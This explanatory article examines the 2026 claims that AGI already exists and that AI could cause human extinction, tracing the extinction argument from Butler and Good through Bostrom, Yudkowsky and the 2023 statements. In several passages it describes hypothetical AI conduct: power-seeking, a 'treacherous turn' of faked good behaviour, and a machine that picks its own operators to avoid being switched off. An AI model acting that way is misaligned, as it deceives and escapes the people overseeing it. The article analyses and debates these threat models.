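# Public claims that AI will cause human extinction and that AGI already exists

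## What do the two claims say?

In September 2026, two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) reached a mass audience within a week of each other. The existing-AGI claim is that a current system is already an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad, flexible ability at about the human level. The extinction claim is that advanced AI could kill all humans. On 3 September, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ended a press briefing on its new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Five days later, Jacob Coxon, who was leaving the rival developer Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

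The two claims rest on different evidence, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

### The terms

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They now run chatbots and agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *Welcome to the AGI era*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires an AI to match the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, requires human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and its glossary calls AGI hypothetical. Some researchers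 would rather drop the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so it is a poor standard for generality.

The claim that AGI exists is neither true nor false until the speaker says which definition of AGI they mean. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems researchers tested in 2025 fall short of the standard of a well-educated adult. Despite strong scores on knowledge, they had severe gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. A system with those gaps might still do a great deal of paid work, and so might count as AGI under a definition based on such work.

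Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone building it, defines it more strictly in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, as AI that can substantially surpass humanity as a whole in economic, scientific and military activity. Breadth of ability and level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, whereas the early LLMs were general but barely articulate.

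Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system may be highly capable but pursue other aims.

Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent loss of human influence over events, which people might live through in material comfort.

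### The chain behind the extinction claim

The extinction claim is the end of an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AI reaches human level soon.
2. It then improves far beyond human level.
3. Its aims differ from ours.
4. We cannot stop it.
5. Everyone dies.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sets out the whole chain of reasoning in its proponents' own words. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an earlier and more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argued from six premises about the period to 2070: (1) powerful AI that plans and acts will become feasible; (2) there will be strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss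 will be an existential catastrophe.

The argument works only if every premise holds, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises above an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33% (0.8^5). Carlsmith's estimates for his own premises multiplied to roughly 5%, a figure he later raised.

The argument that AI will soon reach human level depends on a definition of human level and a reason to expect it soon. MIRI wrote that it could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI took two decades. The date matters because a later arrival would leave more time to work on alignment.

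**Far beyond human level.** Human ability is not a natural ceiling. MIRI's favourite example is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to produce the same leap in every field. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, while much research has to wait for experiments in the physical world. MIRI concedes that minds running 10,000 times faster than ours would not develop technology 10,000 times faster, but it expects them to find ways round most delays. Whether the leap takes weeks or decades depends on how far they could do this, which is an open question.

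**Different aims.** MIRI starts from the fact that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, but they cannot tell what aims, if any, it has picked up. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat, a good guide to nutrition until junk food came along. An AI could likewise do well in training by pursuing something that only correlates with what its developers wanted. Nearly any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to seek both.

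Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this last step. He argues that even if power would help with many goals, that does not show that an agent will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but misalignment that slight is not enough for the argument. It requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or wants something else so much that people hardly matter to it.

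Thorstad doubts that training produces such systems, and reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The model declined and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence because, as MIRI had already observed, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values its answers express. But Thorstad is still right that proponents need to argue that training would produce aims that are wrong to that degree.

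The extinction claim assumes that nobody stops the AI. People would have to miss the danger, see it but fail to shut the system down, or shut one system down while a competitor's kept running. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the views of two guests of the podcaster Lex Fridman on this point. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects advances to spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people's own AI assistants to screen out hostile ones, much as a spam filter does. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replies in effect that extinction allows no second try, and that permanent safety would take enormously complex software with no bugs for a century or more. Even if his argument is sound, it shows only that safety can't be guaranteed, not that it will fail.

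**Everyone dies.** Losing control of AI is not the same as going extinct. Humans live all over the planet in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an extinction argument must explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. MIRI's explanation is that a superintelligence would use up what humans live on, remove them as possible rivals, or make the Earth uninhabitable with waste heat from its industry. Others who fear losing control don't go as far as saying that everyone will die. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, as writing that after a permanent loss of control "most people could die".

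Popular versions of the extinction claim leave out much of the argument. In the passages that Huamani (2026) quotes in *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon wrote that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and that some people in the field think AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. In these passages, Coxon gives a date, the leap beyond human level and part of the reason nobody could stop it, but doesn't explain why the systems would use their power against people or why nobody would survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came closer to the question of aims when he backed Coxon the next day. He wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). But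 the lack of a plan is not in itself a reason to expect lethal aims.

Gaps of this kind are normal in spoken argument. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind them, from Fridman's hours-long interviews. They found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never voiced. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts outright but left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unspoken.

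The chain is also only one route to extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one. Doubting the story about misaligned aims doesn't rule out other routes, such as a state using an obedient AI to make weapons.

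### Neither claim implies the other

Four academics argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that AGI already exists. Even if they are right, it might not cause human extinction, because it might stay near human level, be aligned well enough, or be easy to switch off. If AGI does not exist, the extinction claim could still be true, because it concerns future machines. It would at most be less urgent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further and argues that AI could threaten human existence without ever being human-level, general or superintelligent.

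People do in fact hold all four combinations.

| | Extinction is a serious danger | Dread of extinction is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI exists** | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google |
| **AGI does not exist yet** | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI | Yann LeCun |

The evidence for placing Brockman is the weakest. He told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes him as saying only that it is "not unreasonable to feel" so. On danger, he, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" in *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's website. They gave no odds, and they were writing about superintelligence rather than AGI.

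Agüera y Arcas fits his cell better. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In another 2023 essay, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, he and three co-authors argued that focusing on extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing.

MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky and president Soares argue that building superhuman AI would by default lead to loss of control, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In their account, the direct cause of human extinction would be superintelligence. AGI is relevant because MIRI expects systems of human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence.

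A language model paraphrased a 2024 interview with LeCun to produce his conclusion that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, but he has said much the same many times. In that interview, he also said human-level AI was at least a decade away.

### Why one claim sounds like support for the other

Part of the trouble is the term "AGI" itself. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "many people nowadays, when they use the 'AGI' term", mean superintelligence or something like consciousness. Official definitions add to the confusion with superintelligence, since OpenAI's charter describes AGI as outperforming humans. A listener who hears that AGI has arrived may conclude that AI has already surpassed human level and that only the frightening part of the chain is left. The source of the claims also matters, because the companies that announce AGI employ people who warn of extinction, and in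 September both messages came out of the same small industry in the same week.

If AGI already exists, that establishes only the first step in the argument for extinction. It should still worry someone more if their only doubt was whether machines could ever match humans. But if AGI arrived with the LLMs of 2023, as Agüera y Arcas holds, then three years have passed without superintelligence, which counts against MIRI's claim that AGI would quickly lead to it. MIRI can fairly answer that a 2023 chatbot is not what it meant by human level, but then the existence of AGI in Agüera y Arcas's sense does not support MIRI's case either.

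The two camps disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, not the present state of AI. When Koçak and colleagues traced disputes over existential risk to their roots, they found that 40% of the roots concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and 19% concerned facts about the present. Whether AGI exists is a question of present fact and definition, so agreeing on an answer would leave most of the dispute about extinction unresolved.

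## Where did the story of machines ending humanity come from?

Nearly every step of the extinction argument is older than the companies now building AI. Writers and mathematicians added the steps one at a time over 150 years. Several of the texts people now quote as early warnings do not predict extinction. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of the early arguments, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) found no single inventor and wrote that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from person to person.

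### From Butler to Turing

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* was published, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that develops much faster than animals do, because people keep selecting the more useful machines. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

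Butler thought people would become to their machine successors what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat them kindly rather than kill them, since they would need humans to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. He still ended by urging his readers to destroy every machine at once, adding that if they no longer could, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, because the letter also has a long footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe.

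Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and first performed in Prague the next year, contributed the idea of robots killing all humans. It also introduced the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef coined from the Czech for drudgery, according to Seton Hill University's page on the play. Čapek's Robots are living workers, made in vats from a substitute for protoplasm. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and their manifesto includes an order to "kill all mankind" but save the factories and railways.

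The play also explains why nobody stops making Robots in time. Human births have ceased, and the universities petition for limits on Robot production. But the company's shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers are ordering Robots "like mad". Butler's point about dependence returns at the end, when the Robots have killed the people who could make more of them and the formula has been burned. Čapek thought critics made too much of the machines, and wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

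In a 1951 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, forecast the machine takeover that earlier stories had imagined. He said that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", though he did not say they would kill people. He gave no date in that lecture, but elsewhere he called the prospect "remote" though "not astronomically remote", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015). Proudfoot thinks he was partly making fun of his listeners' fears.

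### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the takeover an argument with premises. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
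3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also explained why anyone would build such a machine. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since having children is an easier way to make a human brain. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

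The explosion does not follow from the steps before it, though Gizmodo calls the passage a "simple and elegant proof". A machine that beats every human designer may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if each machine can build a better one, the gains may shrink. If every generation is 10% better than the last, then after 50 rounds of redesign the machines are more than 100 times better than the first. If the gain instead halves each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), they level off at about 21% better than the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones.

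Good also did not mention extinction in this argument. His only hint of danger was the proviso at the end, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might instead make the human race redundant.

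Good was blunter in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people, which is now called the alignment problem. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Meanwhile, it could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".

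In 1998 Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the first line of his paper should be "extinction". The remark appears in autobiographical notes, written in the third person, that James Barrat published in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

Good's readers made a similar change, sometimes without noticing. In 2012 a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a Cambridge centre, CSER, to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. The announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, starts from Good's paper and describes the machine as the last invention that mankind "will ever make". Good had written "need ever make", meaning that machines would do our inventing for us, but a reader can take "will" to mean that nobody will be left to invent anything.

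Good's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and nobody did. But he expected the first one to be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reinforcement and handled ordinary language with ease, which fairly describes today's leading systems.

### A deadline, a magazine and a forum

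Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, added a date to the story. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that "the human era" would end shortly after. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Because he knew enthusiasts had been making such claims for decades, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

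Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway process but not its worst consequences. He argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that confining it would fail. If a person were locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, the prisoner could surely use some years of their own time to come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them. Laws would fail too, he argued, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Dennis Feltham Jones had based his 1966 novel *Colossus* on a similar race between the superpowers, but Vinge presented such races as a general rule of competition.

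Vinge was more guarded about extinction, which he called "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest. He also said the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and progress might stall before the gap closed.

The idea reached a much wider readership in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which grew out of a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, that Joy had given the previous October. Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves and spread. In its summary,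 the magazine warned that these technologies threatened to make humans "an endangered species".

Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research, a remedy he called relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks on a website for technological optimists, called the remedy unrealistic and accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" of what others had already written.

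Much of that earlier discussion took place on a mailing list that the Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technology, started in 1991. Muehlhauser credits the list with many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed in public. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, but he soon came to believe that it would be lethal unless its makers got its aims right. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from the intelligence explosion that Good had proposed.

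Čapek's Robots resent their masters and want to rule, but Yudkowsky described a danger that didn't depend on malice. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, he wrote that an AI need neither love you nor hate you, since you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The idea had precedents. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), for example, robots ordered to keep people from harm end up lobotomising those who resist. But Yudkowsky argued that lethal indifference was what to expect by default, and he gathered readers who would work on the problem. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning where the danger of AI was a constant subject.

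Bostrom then made the argument in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. He contends that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, and that most such goals would lead a machine to seek power, the step that Thorstad disputes. The central chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, retells the book's most famous example, in which a machine with the harmless-sounding job of making paperclips consumes the Earth's resources, humans included. Bostrom also warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine might behave well only until it is strong enough not to need to. Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* already had a program that faked its own death and grew in secret. Bostrom's contribution was to arrange such possibilities into a systematic case and examine the replies.

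### The famous names of 2014 and 2015

LessWrong's readers had been waiting for *Superintelligence* for more than a year before it was published, and one asked in May 2013 when they could buy it. Within months of its publication, some of the most famous people in the world were repeating the book's main conclusion to people who had never heard of LessWrong.

The physicist Stephen Hawking began warning about AI in the spring of 2014, before the book was out. With Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, he wrote in *The Huffington Post* that creating AI would be the biggest event in history but "might also be the last", a phrase quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*. In *The Independent*'s version, the sentence continues "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because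 people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that in building it "we are summoning the demon".

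The people behind these warnings had ties to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute that same year. Tallinn had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing and was the software engineer who helped found the Cambridge centre. Hawking, Musk, Russell, Wilczek and Bostrom all became advisers to the new institute, and in January 2015 Musk gave it $10 million for research. Of the four who signed the *Huffington Post* article, only Russell had made a career in AI.

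In the same month, the institute published an open letter that many AI researchers signed alongside the celebrities. The mildly worded letter described the possible benefits of AI as huge, suggested that an end to disease and poverty was not unthinkable, and called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It did not use the word "extinction". A longer accompanying document covered jobs, driverless cars, weapons and privacy, and discussed the chance of losing control of a superintelligence only towards the end.

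News outlets made the letter sound more alarming than it was. In their headlines, CNET reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines", and the BBC reported that they had pledged "to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for research to expand. *The Guardian* kept closer to the text, reporting a call for research to avoid "pitfalls". The editors had some excuse, since two of the signatories had just spoken of demons and the end of the human race. But the letter's moderation had helped to attract researchers who would not have endorsed either remark, and the headlines made those researchers appear to support the stronger claim.

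The flurry is barely visible in one long-run count of newspaper articles. Two scholars writing in The Conversation collected 9,380 articles, published in three American newspapers between 1980 and 2023, that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" about nuclear war, disease, climate or AI. Almost none of those published through 2015 were about AI. The search would miss a report on Hawking that used neither word, so it shows only that the newspapers did not yet routinely describe AI as a possible apocalypse. Until 2022 the extinction claim remained mostly a concern of research institutes, online forums and the new AI laboratories, including OpenAI, which Musk helped found in December 2015.

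### Is it an old apocalypse in technical dress?

Some critics think the history explains the belief better than the arguments do. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made an early version of this case in "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article about Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found that their books followed the outline of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, with a corrupt world, a coming transformation, and new bodies in a perfected realm. Both men were optimists, and Geraci analysed their promise of paradise.

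Thelot extends the comparison to the people who expect disaster. He lists six stages of a millenarian story: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. The misaligned superintelligence corresponds to the Antichrist, and the researcher who solves alignment to the saviour. The comparison fits those who believe that aligned AI would bring abundance for ever, but it fits the bare extinction claim poorly, because that claim includes no rescue, no chosen few and nothing afterwards. Thelot nonetheless infers from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties". That doesn't follow, because a story can express an old anxiety and still describe a real hazard.

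In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor looks to recent history rather than religion, and argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. Since then, he writes, the public has moved from one expected doom to the next: aerial bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. In his account, each fear begins with intellectuals describing something that would be fatal if taken far enough. Some of them then make looser assumptions and vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years people lose interest.

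Landau-Taylor gives a good account of how the extinction claim spread, and both Good's proviso and the wording of the 2015 letter were treated the way he describes. He is more careful about whether the claim is true, granting that each prediction "has its own internal reasoning", which people should judge separately. He specifically objects that the forecasters leap from "possible in principle" to "soon".

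James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he treats the fear of AI as one more panic in a long line and writes that every earlier one turned out to be mistaken. He cites writers of the 1960s and 1970s who predicted an age of famine and said the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has 8 billion. He also mocks a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic could kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis suggests.

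The two critics also disagree about nuclear weapons, the most important case. Lewis regards them as the only technology that has ever posed a real existential threat, and as the model for all the imaginary ones. Landau-Taylor thinks that even a full nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild.

Using the list as evidence against the next prediction has two further problems. First, some of the dangers receded because people acted on the warnings, so those warnings were not false alarms. Landau-Taylor himself mentions the replacement of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and the filters that governments required in the 1970s. Second, nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors would see only failed ones, whether the risk had been large or small. Failed predictions of famine and collapse are more informative, because people would have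 survived to record correct ones.

Failed forecasts are mainly a reason to be less confident about dates. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and Good forecast ultraintelligence by 2000. Both described a plausible mechanism but got the schedule badly wrong. Rough Type's *The last invention* suggests that the change from hope to fear since Good's day may reflect a change in us more than in the future. That may be so, but Good had already written of extermination in 1959, when computers still filled rooms. He reached the idea by asking what a machine cleverer than its makers would try to do.

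## How did extinction warnings become news after ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, journalists wrote mostly about copyright and about students using it to cheat. In Techdirt's *2023*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a sharp critic of the extinction claim, argues that the turning point in the coverage came in February 2023, when Kevin Roose of The New York Times described how Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Roose's article was not about extinction, but it showed a very large audience a machine that appeared to want something. By 12 June, *TIME* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. A letter, an essay, a resignation and a one-sentence statement came between Roose's article and that cover.

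### Spring 2023

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the mild letter of 2015. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted a public, verifiable pause, which governments would impose if the laboratories did not agree to one. Developers and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also listed longer-term demands, including new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

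The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories came closest when they asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This was one of four questions, and others covered propaganda and lost jobs. More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter came out, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the total later passed 31,000.

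*Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with expert signatories, found that a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk, but many cared far more about problems AI was already causing. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi valued the letter because tech leaders were at last saying that AI is "too important to leave it to the free market". The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people believed the extinction claim.

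Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay that TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, states would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip and keep lowering the cap on the computing power anyone could use. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

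The airstrike proposal quickly overshadowed the rest of the essay. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt summarised it as "data centers should be bombed", which leaves out the treaty and the condition. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said such talk was becoming indistinguishable from "an apocalyptic religion". Two days after publication, Yudkowsky added a note saying he had never suggested using nuclear weapons. He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. The essay does say that, but his critics had grounds to call it extreme, because he also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

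On 1 May, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's chatbots. At first he talked mainly about misuse. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, reports that he feared a flood of fake images and text, the loss of jobs, and "bad actors". His much-quoted regret about his life's work was also about misuse.

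Two days later, Hinton went much further at a conference, which Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He spoke of an "existential threat" and said it was quite conceivable that humanity was "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He argued that someone would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and that gaining more control would soon be one of them. He also said that when one copy of a model learns something, every copy can know it, whereas people have to teach each other slowly.

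Little of this was new to readers of Bostrom, and Yudkowsky had been giving similar warnings for two decades from outside the universities. But Hinton had helped to build the technology and was now publicly changing his mind. He told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, Fortune (2023) reported. Until recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less. He had not signed the pause letter, had no remedy to offer, and thought it naive to expect companies and countries to stop competing.

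### Why one sentence travelled further than an argument

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement urging the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement gives no cause, date, probability or remedy, as Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, intended. He told reporters that he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list dilutes the message, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he said that with longer statements "people might object to small details".

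Readers can reject a five-step argument at any of its steps. To sign the single sentence, they only had to agree that the danger deserves serious attention, and people can reach that conclusion from very different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%, since 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. People who disagreed about what to do could also sign it. Fortune suggested that this was "no doubt a big draw" for the company heads, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. The pause letter had called for them to stop work, and few people at the leading laboratories had signed it.

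The sentence made no argument, so its power to persuade came from the people who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed three Turing Award winners and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives another purpose, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but speaking up is much less risky once hundreds of colleagues have signed in public and everyone knows that everyone has seen the list.

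A small, informal trial of Yudkowsky's essay suggests how readers respond to such warnings. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, one member described showing the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the danger seriously because experts did, and favoured slowing down. The second found the essay overwrought and noticed missing links in the argument. Four friends are too few to prove much, but the first had accepted the conclusion on authority without following the reasoning, and the May statement likewise gave readers the experts' conclusion without their reasoning.

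The sentence was also easy to exaggerate because it was so short. The center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had said only that both risks should be global priorities, not that they were equally large.

### From the sentence to Bletchley Park

Politicians could read the whole statement aloud in ten seconds, and two leaders did. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She used it to argue for passing the EU's AI Act and for an international body on AI like the one that reviews climate science.

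The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence on 26 October in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He first listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, then described losing control of AI as among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He attributed the sentence to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", although the signatories also included executives and people in other professions. He said people should not lose sleep over this risk at the moment, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that governments had to act when the developers themselves gave such warnings, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

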